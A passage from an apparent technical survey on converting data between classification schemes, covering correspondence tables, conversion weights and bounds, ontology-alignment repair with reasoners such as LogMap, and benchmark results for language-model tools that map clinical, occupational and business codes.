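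For example, suppose the source scheme separates 100 bicycle shops from 100 bicycle repairers. The intermediate scheme puts them all under "bicycle trade", and the receiving scheme separates retail from repair again. Half of the bicycle trade is retail, so the chained weights assign 50 shops to retail and 50 to repair, and split the repairers the same way. The totals are right, at 100 each, but all the shops should have gone to retail and all the repairers to repair. With 150 shops and 50 repairers, the same weights would still give 100 of each, so the totals would also be wrong.

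Chaining also creates false links. The bicycle example has two correct links, from shops to retail and from repairers to repair, but the chain produces four. If a code in the source scheme links to three intermediate codes, and each intermediate code links to four receiving codes, the chain can produce twelve candidates. A second intermediate scheme could multiply that number again.

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, offers software for this in an R package called correspondenceTables. Chasiotis, Stavropoulos and colleagues describe it in *Creating Correspondence Tables Between Two Statistical Classifications*. One function joins tables through any number of intermediate schemes and returns what its documentation calls a candidate table. It joins only the links, without multiplying weights, and adds several flags:

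- "Unmatched" marks a row that has a code at only one end.
- "Redundancy" marks a pair of codes that the chain reaches by more than one route.
- "Review" marks a code with several matches when the user has specified that it should have only one.

By default, the function stops if more than 20% of the rows lack a code at either end. These checks would not separate the true bicycle links from the false ones, because all four rows are complete and "Review" would flag all of them or, if the user had not asked for it, be absent. Someone has to read the definitions and delete the false links, which run from shops to repair and from repairers to retail.

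### Converting without weights

Another function in the package converts totals. It uses weights if the table has them and otherwise divides each total equally among the linked codes. In the documentation's example, A1 has a value of 100 and links to B1 and B2, while A2 has a value of 50 and links only to B1. The function returns 100 for B1 and 50 for B2.

The function also reports the share of the input it mapped, which is 100% here even though the division of A1 is a guess. An agent could easily mistake that figure for a sign of accuracy. The function also rescales the weights for each source code to add up to 1, which can hide another problem. If the weights were 0.5 and 0.3 because a fifth of the cases have no place in the receiving scheme, the function would change them to 0.625 and 0.375, distributing the missing fifth between the two receiving codes.

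Without weights, an agent can still calculate how large or small each total could be, provided the table lists every possible link:

- The smallest possible value of N_t is the sum of N_s over the source categories that link only to *t*.
- The largest is the sum of N_s over all the source categories that link to *t*.

In the package's example, B1 must be between 50 and 150, B2 must be between 0 and 100, and they must add up to 150. If both belong to the same broader category, the agent can therefore report that category's total exactly. Outside information can also narrow the range. If an expert is confident that between 40% and 70% of the firms in "printing and design" are printers, then the number of printers among 1,000 such firms is between 400 and 700.

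FAO took a simpler approach when it moved its agricultural data to the UN's product classification. It was reluctant to ask countries for double-coded data because the extra work might have made them less likely to respond, so it gave each old category's main link to the new classification a weight of 1 and every other link 0. Algeria's 724,894 tons of dates in 2011 included fresh and dried fruit, but the converted data put them all under fresh dates. The guidelines suggest explaining this in the metadata. An agent that read only the figures might conclude that Algeria produced no dried dates.

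For some many-to-many links, FAO changed the receiving categories instead. The UN's code 01319 covers other tropical and subtropical fruits. FAO's old data grouped subtropical fruit with a different category, so FAO removed subtropical fruit from its own version of 01319. This prevented a break in FAO's figures, but an agent that combined FAO's 01319 figures with those from an office using the UN's definition would be adding up different sets of fruit.

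FAO and the UN Statistics Division also accept breaks in a series when reliable weights are unavailable. An agent could do the same by reporting the old and new categories separately. The user would lose the long trend but would not see a change that the conversion created.

### How official tables are made and disputed

An agent will usually do better with an official correspondence table than with links it works out itself, but official tables vary in completeness and authority. The UN Statistics Division's guidelines for new classifications require correspondences between international schemes on the same subject, such as two revisions of ISIC, but only recommend them between schemes on different subjects, such as industries and products. A new scheme can be recognised as an international standard without even the required tables, so it may come into use before they exist.

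The customs tables show how disagreements can end up in a finished table. The World Customs Organization's staff prepared the tables from the 2022 edition of the Harmonized System to the 2028 edition, and the committee responsible for the system examined them. During this work, members disagreed about where a small number of goods belonged under the 2022 edition. The committee did not rule on the question, and the tables include every link that several countries supported.

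When a correspondence table links one set of goods to several categories, it can mean that countries classify the same product differently, rather than that its category has split. In data from a single country, one of those links may be right for every shipment, so giving them equal weights would be wrong even as a rough guess. The World Customs Organization refers users to national or regional tables for these cases, where they exist.

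The tables also have a gap at heading 21.07. Goods could move into its two new codes, 2107.10 and 2107.90, from so many places that the staff could not list them all, so the tables give only the chapters the goods might come from. An agent that expected a code in every row would fail here, and the bounds above would fail too because the list of links is incomplete. The organisation describes the tables as a guide without legal status and says it may still amend them, so an agent should record which version it used.

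Industry codes are changing at the same time. The UN has revised ISIC (Rev. 5), the EU has revised its adaptation, NACE (Rev. 2.1), and Spain has revised its own version of NACE (CNAE-2025). Spanish law now requires public registers to use CNAE-2025 to classify economic activities. Firms whose old code links to a single new one are easy to convert. Spain's statistical institute surveyed 110,000 businesses whose old code had several possible successors, and added a question about the new code to two large business surveys.

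The institute used the answers to train CodIA, a program that suggests a CNAE-2025 code from a description of a business. Users can also enter the old code. The surveys and older data supplied about 420,000 examples. The first version chose the right one of 664 codes 63% of the time. Barragán and colleagues then added the official explanatory notes, as well as synonyms and invented descriptions from language models, which raised accuracy to 69%. On a harder test that included questions the public had sent to the institute, accuracy was 53% with the added examples and 41% without them.

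CodIA can also list several codes for a person to choose from. At the setting that produced the longest lists, it returned eight codes on average, and the right one was among them about 85% of the time. Insee's language models came fairly close to that rate with a single answer when they chose only from the codes the official table allowed. The two results come from different countries and test sets, but they suggest that a table can be useful even when it leaves more than one possible code, because it shortens the list of options.

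### Tables built with language models

Official tables take experts years to make, and many pairs of schemes have none. Purja Pun and colleagues tested whether a language model could produce a table linking editions of the ICD. For each old code, their program found about five new codes with similar descriptions. It then prompted Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, to select every one with the same or nearly the same meaning.

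The test of the method covered three chapters, on digestive, infectious and respiratory diseases. Precision and recall compare the model's links with those in a reference table based on official mappings. CM is the American edition and AM is the Australian one.

| Conversion | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM | 0.63–0.71 | 0.75–0.85 |
| ICD-10-CM to ICD-9-CM | 0.60–0.70 | 0.68–0.83 |
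| ICD-10-AM to ICD-11 | 0.47–0.58 | 0.64–0.76 |
| ICD-11 to ICD-10-AM | 0.54–0.63 | 0.53–0.77 |

Simply accepting the five most similar codes found slightly more of the correct links but had a precision of only about 0.2. The language model therefore removed many false candidates, but at least 29% of its links were not in the reference table, and an agent could not easily tell which ones.

Some of those links may be acceptable. When the model chose a broader parent code, between 11% and 37% of its choices were the parent of a correct code. The reference for the Australian edition and ICD-11 may also contain false links of the kind in the bicycle example, because Purja Pun and colleagues built it by chaining two official tables through the international ICD-10.

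In other respects the test was easier than real use. The researchers removed links between different chapters from the reference, so the model never had to find them. They also gave it only descriptions, without coding rules. On that basis, a link from pneumonia to pneumonia would seem exact, even though the ICD-10 rules move some deaths from pneumonia to other categories. Purja Pun and colleagues intend the output as a draft for experts to check. Programs can also check some of the logic. *From Certified Pairs to a Certified Hub* (2026) presents one that downgrades links stated too strongly.

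The model's table has no weights either. Shi and colleagues estimate weights from health records. Like AutoMap, they learn vectors from codes that occur together, then look for a combination of ICD-10 vectors that reproduces the vector of an ICD-9 code. The resulting weights describe how the vectors combine, not what share of patients belongs to each new code, so an agent should not use them in the formula for N_t.

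Models do much worse when they have to supply the codes from memory. In *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) analysed 752.6 million Chinese job advertisements and needed an official occupation for each. Working from memory, six leading models invented or mismatched the official codes for 80% to 100% of the job titles. Matching titles by similarity failed differently, placing a "health-checkup client manager", a sales job, near laboratory doctors.

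A model made no errors on a hand-labelled sample of titles when it chose from a short list of retrieved codes, but having it decide on every title separately would have been slow and expensive. The other accurate method, which included the full list of occupations in each prompt, would have cost about 9.7 million yuan per 100 million titles.

The recruitment platforms had already sorted most advertisements into their own categories, such as "Internet/AI > back-end development > .NET". Chen and colleagues therefore had a model link each category to the official schemes once, and stored the result. The model linked the .NET category to 15-1252, software developers, in the American classification. Every advertisement in that category receives the code by lookup, even if its title is new. If an advertisement has no platform category, the program assigns a code by vote among similar titles that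 already have one.

Storing the links makes the results repeatable, since a newer model cannot change the codes of old advertisements. It also lets a person review thousands of categories instead of hundreds of millions of titles. But one wrong link affects every advertisement in the category, every month. The method also assigns each platform category to a single occupation. If employers put both programmers and their managers under .NET, all of them are coded as software developers. The error-free result does not rule this out, because the design in that test chose a code for each title.

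If the original descriptions are available, an agent can skip the table and code the cases again under the receiving scheme. *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this, OPERAG. It retrieves entries from a classification's published index and has a language model choose among them, so it needs no labelled training data. On 36,062 job descriptions from a health study in Asia, it chose the right detailed occupation 42.6% of the time. Human coders agreed with each other 51% to 56% of the time. Older programs reach 46% to 79% on data like those they were trained on, but 17% to 26% on data from elsewhere.

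An accuracy of 42.6% would be far too low for listing the people in a particular occupation. But the researchers wanted the codes to estimate exposure to hazards at work, and OPERAG was right about exposure 89.9% to 98.6% of the time. Many of the wrong occupations it chose probably involve the same hazards as the right ones, and the figures may also be high because many jobs involve little exposure.

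## Ontology matching and the repair of faulty mappings

Some errors in a correspondence table become visible only when a program considers several links together. Computer scientists who match ontologies have built programs that test whether a set of links leads to a contradiction and, if it does, remove links until the contradiction disappears.

### What formal definitions add to a code list

A code list gives an agent codes, names and often a hierarchy. An ontology can also state what must be true of everything in a category, usually in the Web Ontology Language, OWL. For example:

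- SupportRally ⊑ Protest means that every support rally is a protest.
- Protest ⊓ Cooperation ⊑ ⊥ means that nothing is both a protest and an act of cooperation. The symbol ⊥ stands for the empty category, and categories that can't share members are called disjoint.
- Exporter ≡ Firm ⊓ (foreign revenue ≥ 10%) means that exporters are exactly the firms that earn at least a tenth of their revenue abroad.

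A program called a reasoner derives the consequences of an ontology's statements. It can use the definition of an exporter and a firm's accounts to decide whether the firm qualifies, without relying on the everyday meaning of "exporter". It can also use a disjointness statement to detect that two claims about a category conflict, and logical repair depends on finding such conflicts.

### From candidates to an alignment

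The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) has compared matching programs on shared tests since 2004. In its Anatomy test, they link 2,744 categories of mouse anatomy to 3,304 categories of human anatomy. There are about nine million possible pairs, and the answer key contains 1,516 of them. Matching programs therefore usually work in stages:

1. A fast comparison of names and synonyms proposes plausible pairs.
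2. A slower comparison gives each pair a confidence score, often using neighbouring categories as well.
3. The program selects links that fit together, for example by allowing each category only one partner.
4. A reasoner looks for contradictions, and the program removes links that cause them.
5. A person decides on the links that remain uncertain.

Some programs skip stages or change the order. Researchers then compare the finished alignment with the answer key and calculate its precision, its recall and its F1, which is high only when both of the others are. The program that Rovai (2026) describes in *Open Ontologies* produced 1,154 links on the Anatomy test, about 1,111 of them correct:

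precision = 1,111 ÷ 1,154 = 0.963

recall = 1,111 ÷ 1,516 = 0.733

F1 = 2 × 0.963 × 0.733 ÷ (0.963 + 0.733) = 0.832

These measures count every link equally, regardless of how many records depend on it. A wrong link for "protest" could spoil more of an agent's answers than a hundred wrong links for rare categories.

### A repair by hand

Suppose somebody writes the invented gatherings database and CAMEO as ontologies. In the database, support rallies and opposition marches are both kinds of protest. In CAMEO's ontology, protest and diplomatic cooperation are disjoint. A matching program proposes three links and scores them either by comparing names or by comparing definitions. The scores here are invented:

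| Link | Score from names | Score from definitions | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every protest in the database is a CAMEO protest | 1.00 | 0.60 | No, because of support rallies |
| Every support rally is diplomatic cooperation | 0.30 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Every opposition march is a CAMEO protest | 0.50 | 0.90 | Yes |

The rally link places support rallies under diplomatic cooperation. But the database also classes them as protests, and the protest link places all the database's protests under CAMEO's protest category. Since the two CAMEO categories are disjoint, no event could be a support rally. An alignment that prevents a category from having any members is called incoherent. If the data include a support rally, such as the one for the mayor of Columbus, the combined ontology contradicts itself.

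Removing one link at a time reveals the cause. The contradiction remains without the march link, but removing either the protest link or the rally link resolves it. Those two links are therefore the smallest set that causes the contradiction.

With the scores from definitions, the program removes the protest link, because 0.60 is lower than 0.80. This is the right repair, since support rallies now count as cooperation and opposition marches as protests.

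Repair using the scores from names removes the true rally link and keeps the false link. The rally in Columbus then counts as a CAMEO protest, and the reasoner reports no contradiction. The false link would also have gone undetected if the program had never proposed the rally link, or if CAMEO's ontology had not contained the disjointness statement.

Good scores do not always prevent a program from deleting a true link. Suppose the program also proposes that every support rally is a CAMEO protest, with a score of 0.50 based on definitions. The true rally link now conflicts with two false links. The program could resolve the conflict by removing either the true link, which scores 0.80, or both false links, which total 1.10. A program that minimises the total score removed would delete the true link.

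Links with high confidence scores can also be false. *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025) reports that in an OAEI test on ontologies for the circular economy, the links that a program called Matcha scored highest were all false. The scores were still useful for discarding weak links, since removing everything below 0.9 eliminated 176 false links and no correct ones.

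### LogMap and the rule against new relations

An alignment between large ontologies can contain thousands of links, and full OWL reasoning over it can be slow. Jiménez-Ruiz and Cuenca Grau's 2011 paper *LogMap: Logic-Based and Scalable Ontology Matching* describes a program that translates hierarchies, disjointness statements and links into simple if-then rules that a computer can check quickly. When a category turns out to be impossible, LogMap looks for a small set of links to remove, giving priority to those with low confidence. It works from the top of the hierarchy down, because an impossible category makes everything below it impossible too.

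The simplified rules can miss some contradictions, and repairing one category at a time may not give the best overall result. But LogMap stores each equivalence as two one-way links, so it can delete one without the other. If the matching program had declared the two protest categories equivalent, only the claim that every protest in the database is a CAMEO protest would cause the conflict, and LogMap could delete that link and keep the reverse one.

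In *Logic-Based Assessment of the Compatibility of UMLS Ontology Sources* (2011), Jiménez-Ruiz, Cuenca Grau, Horrocks and Berlanga proposed another check, which needs no disjointness statements. Under their conservativity principle, an alignment should not create new relations between categories of the same ontology. For example, FAO's old codes for okra and for other vegetables both became 01239. If an agent mapped both old codes to 01239 as equivalent, a reasoner would conclude that okra and other vegetables were the same category. Marking each old category as narrower than 01239 avoids this.

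Solimando, Jiménez-Ruiz and Guerrini later showed how to repair such violations with the methods used for contradictions, in *Detecting and Correcting Conservativity Principle Violations in Ontology-to-Ontology Mappings* (2014). Their program temporarily treats two categories as disjoint if the original ontology neither relates them nor gives them a common subcategory. A new relation between them then becomes a contradiction. But the new relation may be a correct one that the ontology's makers left out, so the repair could delete a true link.

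### Results from the evaluation campaigns

The OAEI's Conference test uses seven ontologies about organising conferences, which gives 21 pairs to match. These are some of the 2025 results, with each program at its best confidence threshold:

| Program | Precision | Recall | F1 | Incoherent alignments | Conservativity violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIN | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 7 | 111 |
| LogMap | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0 | 21 |
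| Matcha | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 9 | 90 |
| Agent-OM | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 8 | 101 |
| LSMatch | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0 | 2 |
| Identical names only | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.53 | – | – |

LogMap produced no incoherent alignments, and its F1 was almost as high as ALIN's, but about a quarter of its links were not in the answer key. LSMatch's alignments were also coherent, probably in part because it proposed few links that could conflict.

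On the Anatomy test, Matcha had the highest F1, 0.941, but its alignment was incoherent. Only four of the 11 programs produced coherent alignments, and all four were versions of LogMap. Linking only categories with identical names gave a precision of 0.997 and a recall of 0.622. In this test, the same name almost always means the same body part, so a high score does not show that a program could handle two institutions that define "protest" differently.

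The test closest to institutional code lists is Beyond Equivalence, which the OAEI introduced in 2025. Programs must classify pairs of categories as equivalent, one containing the other, or only overlapping. Some of the data come from product classifications used in industry, including GPC and UNSPSC. The answer key for that pair has 255 equivalences, 1,627 links between broader and narrower categories, and 17,738 overlaps.

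A program that found all 255 equivalences and nothing else would have perfect precision but a recall of 1.3%, so its F1 would be about 2.6%. The best F1 any program achieved on this pair was 0.56%. On four of the five pairs of product lists, no program reached 0.6%. The matches in the fifth pair are mostly equivalences, and the best program scored 44% on it. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues conclude that matching beyond equivalence remains an open problem.

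Overlaps are also hard to check by logic. An overlap link means only that some products belong to both categories, so it contradicts little except a statement that none do. OAEI's *2026 Campaign* (2026) lists the Anatomy and Beyond Equivalence tests again, along with a new one on defence and intelligence ontologies.

### People and language models as judges

The OAEI also tests how much programs improve when they can ask a simulated user about uncertain links. The user answers from the answer key but sometimes makes errors. On the Conference test, error-free answers raised ALIN's F1 from 0.665 to 0.790. F1 was 0.708 with 10% errors and 0.635 with 20% errors, which was lower than without a user.

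Errors hurt ALIN's results because most of the links it asked about were false, so even a modest error rate produced many wrong "yes" answers. With 20% errors, only 35.5% of the "yes" answers were correct. LogMap asked about fewer than half as many links and was less affected. Its F1 was 0.686 without questions, 0.723 with perfect answers and 0.683 with 20% errors.

Language models can answer such questions more cheaply than experts. In *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment*, Lushnei, Shumskyi and colleagues (2026) gave models only the links that LogMap was unsure about in nine biomedical matching tasks. The model had to say whether the two linked categories meant the same thing, given their names, their parent categories and, in some prompts, synonyms.

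LogMap's own decisions on these links were little better than chance. On average, it accepted 85% of the true links but rejected only 24% of the false ones. The best model overall, Gemini 2.5 Flash, accepted 82% of the true links and rejected 73% of the false ones. At those rates, if half the uncertain links were true, about a quarter of the links the model accepted would be false. The model's effect on the final alignment was similar to that of a simulated expert who was wrong 20% of the time.

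The average F1 rose only from 0.737 to 0.749, partly because the model judged a small part of each alignment and could not add links that LogMap had not proposed. In one task, it rejected more than half of the true links, and the F1 fell from 0.710 to 0.694.

For institutional categories, a larger weakness is that the prompts contained no definitions. The links LogMap is unsure about also typically involve different names or surroundings, so a link between two categories called "protest" might never reach the model. If it did, the prompt would not contain the rule that excludes support rallies.

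*KROMA* (Nguyen, Barcelos and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that retrieves more context, including definitions from outside sources, and asks the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 10. Low-rated answers go to an expert. This would save work if wrong answers got lower ratings, but in tests by Casanova and colleagues, models were about as confident with the wrong definition as with the right one.

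### Language models as matching programs

In *AgentMap*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a language model more of the matching work. For each source category, their system looks for an equivalent in the receiving ontology or, if there is none, the most specific category that contains it. This is closer to what an agent needs than a test with only equivalences, because the agent does not know in advance whether an exact counterpart exists.

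AgentMap starts with the five receiving categories whose names and synonyms are most similar to the source category's. If the model picks one as equivalent, a second prompt has it check whether that category's closest parent or child fits better. If the model finds no equivalent, it looks for a broader category among the five, then moves up the hierarchy by at most two levels.

With GPT-4.1-mini, AgentMap handled 75.3% to 98.1% of the equivalence cases correctly across four datasets, but only 17.4% to 51.3% of the cases that called for a broader category. Song and colleagues created the broader-category cases by deleting a category's true equivalent from the receiving ontology and using the deleted category's parent as the correct answer. The low scores suggest that the system often chose a near match or the wrong level when no exact counterpart existed. Telling the system in advance that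 it needed a broader category raised accuracy only to between 27.8% and 56.4%, so choosing the right level is itself difficult.

One of AgentMap's rules would also make an agent more likely to misread another institution's categories. The system treats two categories as equivalent if they share a name or synonym, even when the model has found no equivalent. This is sensible for most medical terms, but it would override a model that had correctly distinguished two definitions of "protest".

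Rovai's Open Ontologies lets a language model build and query ontologies through tools, but it matches categories with a fixed formula that combines six measures of similarity, then allows each category at most one partner. F1 on the Anatomy test was about 0.83 with this one-to-one rule, however Rovai weighted the six measures, and 0.728 without it. The gain partly reflects the test, in which few pairs have any information to compare besides names.

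On the 15 Conference pairs that Rovai evaluated, F1 was only 0.438. The method missed 68% of the links in the answer key, mainly because the ontologies describe similar things in different words. The one-to-one rule would also lose correct links between many code lists. For example, ICD-10 replaced the single ICD-9 code for a heart attack with six codes, and a program with this rule could have kept only one of the six links.

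Rovai's other main result concerns reading individual ontologies rather than matching them. Claude Opus 4 had to identify statements in nine ontologies, such as which category a property applies to. It scored an F1 of 0.431 when given only lists of names, 0.323 when given the raw ontology file, and 0.717 when given tools that ran structured queries on the file.

The raw file evidently made the task harder, as the model confused properties with categories and missed statements that ran over several lines. Each figure comes from a single run with a model that is now old. Still, the result suggests that an agent should query a long formal codebook rather than paste it into a prompt. The result does not show that the same tools would help the agent decide whether two institutions' categories match.

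### Links to combinations of categories

Sometimes a category corresponds to a combination of others. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues give the example of an accepted paper, which one conference ontology treats as a category of its own and another describes as a paper with a decision of acceptance:

AcceptedPaper ≡ Paper ⊓ ∃hasDecision.Acceptance

The symbol ∃ means that the paper has at least one decision of that kind. CAMEO's protest category needs a similar link, roughly the Consortium's gatherings without the support rallies but with strikes added:

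CAMEOProtest ≡ (Gathering ⊓ ¬SupportRally) ⊔ Strike

Here ¬ means "not" and ⊔ means "or". A program limited to one-to-one links cannot express this, even if it reads both definitions correctly.

Most programs nevertheless look only for one-to-one links, largely because there are too many combinations to search. If the receiving scheme has 100 categories, each source category could match any of 100 single categories, 4,950 pairs or 161,700 sets of three. The categories in each pair or set of three can also be combined with "and", "or" and "not" in several ways.

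Santos Sousa, Lima and Trojahn (2026) write in *Improving LLM-based Ontology Matching with fine-tuning on synthetic data* that another obstacle is the formal language researchers need in order to score the links automatically, because many language models have seen few examples of it. They tested models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. They selected the relevant parts of each ontology by hand, which made the task easier than it would be in practice.

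Even so, the best F1 for complex links on each of the five datasets was between 0.12 and 0.34, even counting older matching programs. Training a small model on 6,299 artificial examples improved its simple links, but it then produced only one-to-one links. Larger models may do better. In the OAEI's 2025 test of complex links between the original Conference ontologies, the only program entered found none.

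An agent may not need to search so widely. When it has to convert one important category, it can read the two definitions, write a combination itself and ask someone to check it.

### Repairing links between ordinary code lists

Many institutional code lists contain no disjointness statements, so a reasoner can detect few contradictions. These statements can be easy to add. The categories at each level of a statistical classification should be mutually exclusive, so a program could declare all the categories at one level disjoint. OWL can express the 45 pairs among ten top-level groups in one statement.

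One disjointness statement can expose links that cross major groups. For example, a program placed the "health-checkup client manager" near laboratory doctors because of the job's title. Suppose a recruitment platform lists this job under sales, and an agent has linked the platform's sales category to official sales occupations. If sales workers and health professionals are declared disjoint, the link from the client manager to laboratory doctors causes a contradiction, and a repair program can remove it.

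The agent has to describe each link accurately. ICD-9's code for mosquito-borne haemorrhagic fever corresponds to either dengue (A91) or chikungunya (A92.0) in ICD-10. If the agent records every case under the old code as both dengue and chikungunya, the reasoner will find a contradiction. A repair that deletes the second link would classify all the old cases as dengue. The correct statement is MosquitoBorneFever ⊑ A91 ⊔ A92.0, meaning that each case belongs to one new code or the other. This avoids the contradiction, but the agent would still need conversion weights to divide a total between the two codes.

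The agent must also apply disjointness to the right unit. Two diagnosis codes can be mutually exclusive even if one patient has both diseases. If the agent marked patients with dengue and patients with chikungunya as disjoint, a correct record of someone with both infections would look like an error.

Disjointness statements would not help the trade ministry's agent. The customs register and the grant both divide firms into exporters and others. Linking exporters to exporters and others to others creates no contradiction, although it misclassifies 380 of the 10,000 firms. A reasoner would also accept linking each scheme's exporters to the other's non-exporters, because the two schemes have the same structure.

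The reasoner would need a formal definition of the grant and each firm's foreign revenue to detect this error. The 240 firms that have code 4 but earn too little abroad would then contradict the link, as would the 140 qualifying firms without the code. Deleting the link would be correct, but the agent would then have to classify the firms directly from their revenue.

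## Translating categories while an agent is running

Experts usually finish a correspondence table or an alignment before anyone relies on it. An agent often comes across a new source during a task, so it needs either an existing translation or a way to get one.

### Where to put the translation

The trade ministry's agent could get its translation of "exporter" in four ways. Someone could convert the customs register to the grant's definition before the agent reads it. The agent could call a lookup tool that explains code 4. It could query a layer of business terms in which an analyst has defined "exporter" as a formula over the revenue columns. Or it could ask the customs office's agent what code 4 means.

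| Place | Who usually maintains it | What happens when a category is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Converted copy of the data | The team that prepares the data | The conversion drops the record or marks it "unknown", and the agent may never notice |
| Lookup tool | The team that runs the tool, using the scheme keeper's lists | The tool returns nothing, or the nearest wrong code |
| Layer of business terms | Analysts who know the database | The agent cannot find the term, even if the data exist |
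| Exchange between agents | The operators of both agents | The receiving agent can ask for a definition, if the other agent has one |

A converted copy of the data is the easiest version for an agent to use but the hardest for it to check. If the conversion discarded the original codes, the agent cannot tell which firms were put in the wrong category. Hospitals have long exchanged records in standard formats, and Ionescu, Carbone and colleagues (2026), in *Interoperability in Healthcare*, argue that these standards connected the systems without ensuring that the receiver interprets the data as the sender meant them. They want categories to be aligned within the data pipeline rather than beforehand, with language models proposing links, clinical ontologies limiting the possible answers, and practitioners keeping control of the result.

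### Lookup tools for hospital codes

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *EMR-AGENT*, built an agent that works out how an intensive-care database stores a measurement. Heart rate, for example, is item 211 in MIMIC-III, "HeartRateECG" in the European database SICdb, and a column called "heartrate" in eICU. The agent takes these steps:

1. It reads the database's manual, notes from clinical experts and sample values, and picks the tables likely to contain the measurement.
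2. It checks whether any column has the measurement's name.
3. If none does, it queries the database for every distinct combination of code, name and unit.
4. A language model scores each candidate's similarity to the measurement from 0 to 100, and the agent keeps those that score at least 90.

If no candidate reaches the threshold, the agent returns no code. A user can lower the threshold to find more codes, but the agent will also return more wrong ones.

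Two doctors, two nurses and another clinical expert prepared the answer key for 56 measurements. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent's F1 was 0.52 on MIMIC-III, 0.65 on eICU and 0.54 on SICdb, while the best competing method on each database scored 0.21, 0.13 and 0.22. A companion agent that selects patients had an F1 between 0.81 and 0.94, but it received the correct codes whenever a task involved laboratory tests.

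Without the manuals and expert notes, the F1 for finding codes fell to 0.34, 0.32 and 0.14. Part of this drop may be specific to the test, because the notes contain rules the experts followed when making the answer key, such as which tables to use for vital signs. At a new hospital, someone would have to write similar notes.

Wu, Huang and colleagues, in *Clinical Laboratory Terminology Standardization for Semantic Interoperability*, describe LabBridge, which links a hospital's names for laboratory tests to codes in the international standard LOINC. It translates Chinese names into English and retrieves candidate codes. A language model then chooses among them five times, and LabBridge takes the majority choice. A program checks that the chosen code has the right format and exists. If this check fails five times, LabBridge sends the test to an expert.

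The researchers tested LabBridge on 317 test names from a hospital in Guangdong and 288 from the emergency department at Beth Israel. With DeepSeek-V3, LabBridge chose the right code for 90% of the names in both sets. A simpler system that retrieved candidates and chose once reached 49% in Guangdong and 85% at Beth Israel, and the model without retrieval reached 22% and 8%.

All these results came from searching a list of 1,487 common codes. When LabBridge had to search all 104,054 LOINC codes, its accuracy fell to 41% in Guangdong and 39% at Beth Israel. But if the right code is missing from a short list, the tool may return a valid code for a similar test, which would pass the final check and never reach the expert.

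The answer key was also uncertain. The two people who prepared it agreed on only 63.4% of the names. They disagreed mostly about specimens, such as serum or whole blood. A senior doctor settled their disagreements, so for more than a third of the names, LabBridge's accuracy measures agreement with one doctor.

*LabAlignAgent* (Ayad, 2026) used LOINC to connect the laboratory tests of two Saudi hospitals. The system linked 202 of the 262 tests to LOINC. Two experts checked 100 of the links and found 94 correct. The system treats two tests with the same LOINC code as equivalent. For other pairs, a language model compares the tests and gives a confidence score. The system accepts a pair at 0.70 or above, gathers more context between 0.50 and 0.70, and rejects anything lower. It compares only tests with the same unit and specimen, so it would miss a match between glucose tests that one hospital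 reports in mg/dL and the other in mmol/L.

Ayad reports 224 matches between the hospitals, compared with 67 when the model worked without LOINC. Neither figure seems to count pairs of tests. The smaller list contains only 126 tests, so one-to-one matching could produce at most 126 pairs. The 224 equals the 202 LOINC links plus 22, and 67 is also the number of tests the model had linked to LOINC.

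### Business terms above the database

In *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (Kim, Khoeurn and Yoon, 2026), people describe each database in business terms before the agent uses it. Each term has a readable description and the exact column expression it stands for. The agent requests a term, such as ordered revenue, and a compiler returns a working query. The agent can build on that query but is not allowed to inspect the raw tables.

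With Gemini 3 Pro, the agent answered 515 of 547 questions correctly (94.15%) on Spider2-snow, a benchmark of business databases. Kim and colleagues compare this with four published results, ranging from 2.2% to 31.3%, from systems that worked on the raw tables. They acknowledge that those systems lacked the hand-written knowledge about each database. The earlier systems also used older models, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the layer.

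A column missing from the layer is effectively missing from the database until someone adds it to the layer. Kim and colleagues list this among the recurring causes of failure. They also warn that people who keep improving the layer's descriptions to raise a benchmark score may end up writing in the answers to known questions.

In *OGDA*, Zhang, Tsang and colleagues (2026) had language models build the layer. Before seeing any questions, one agent proposes what the columns in a collection of files mean and how they relate, and another checks the proposals against the data. When a third agent later receives a question, it has to read the description of a file's columns before it can open the file.

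The researchers tested OGDA on KramaBench, which has 104 questions about some 1,700 files. These are the scores out of 100:

| Model | OGDA | Best of five other systems | Simple coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 73.0 | 62.2 | 56.4 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 53.0 | 49.7 | 44.1 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 68.5 | 58.1 | 57.8 |

Requiring agents to consult the descriptions seems to have mattered more than making them available. The simple coding agent scored only 60.9 with DeepSeek when it could consult the same ontology but did not have to. Removing the checking agent lowered OGDA's score to 66.6.

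The checking agent can find contradictions with the data, but it cannot establish what an institution meant. One of its tests, for links between key columns, measures how many values two columns share:

overlap = distinct values in both columns ÷ distinct values in the column that has fewer

This works well for customer numbers, but two columns that both contain only "exporter" and "other" would have an overlap of 1, no matter how different their definitions are. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a description can fit the data without reflecting its intended meaning.

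The paper also describes an archaeology spreadsheet that the ontology left out. Several of its columns had the same heading, "Age_ky", and the checking agent rejected the proposed description because it listed only one of them. The agent reading the data therefore found nothing when it searched for the file. It then listed the folder, opened the file by name and received a stored warning about the repeated headings. It still mistook one of the age columns for a climate index, but corrected the error in the next step.

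Zhang and colleagues then sorted the questions on which OGDA lost credit by their main cause. On KramaBench, the agent misinterpreted the task in 32% of these cases, using the wrong population, subset, period, definition or target quantity. This group would include most misread categories, but also misread questions. On another benchmark, DiscoveryBench, 40% of the cases were scoring problems, 29% were answers with the wrong format or scope, and the remaining 31% covered all substantive errors.

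### Which schemes were new to the systems

These results differ in how much each system already knew about the data.

| System | What was new | What it had in advance |
|---|---|---|
| EMR-AGENT on SICdb | Possibly the 2024 version of the database | The manual and expert notes |
| LabBridge in Guangdong | The hospital's own test names | A short list of LOINC codes, adapted to Chinese practice |
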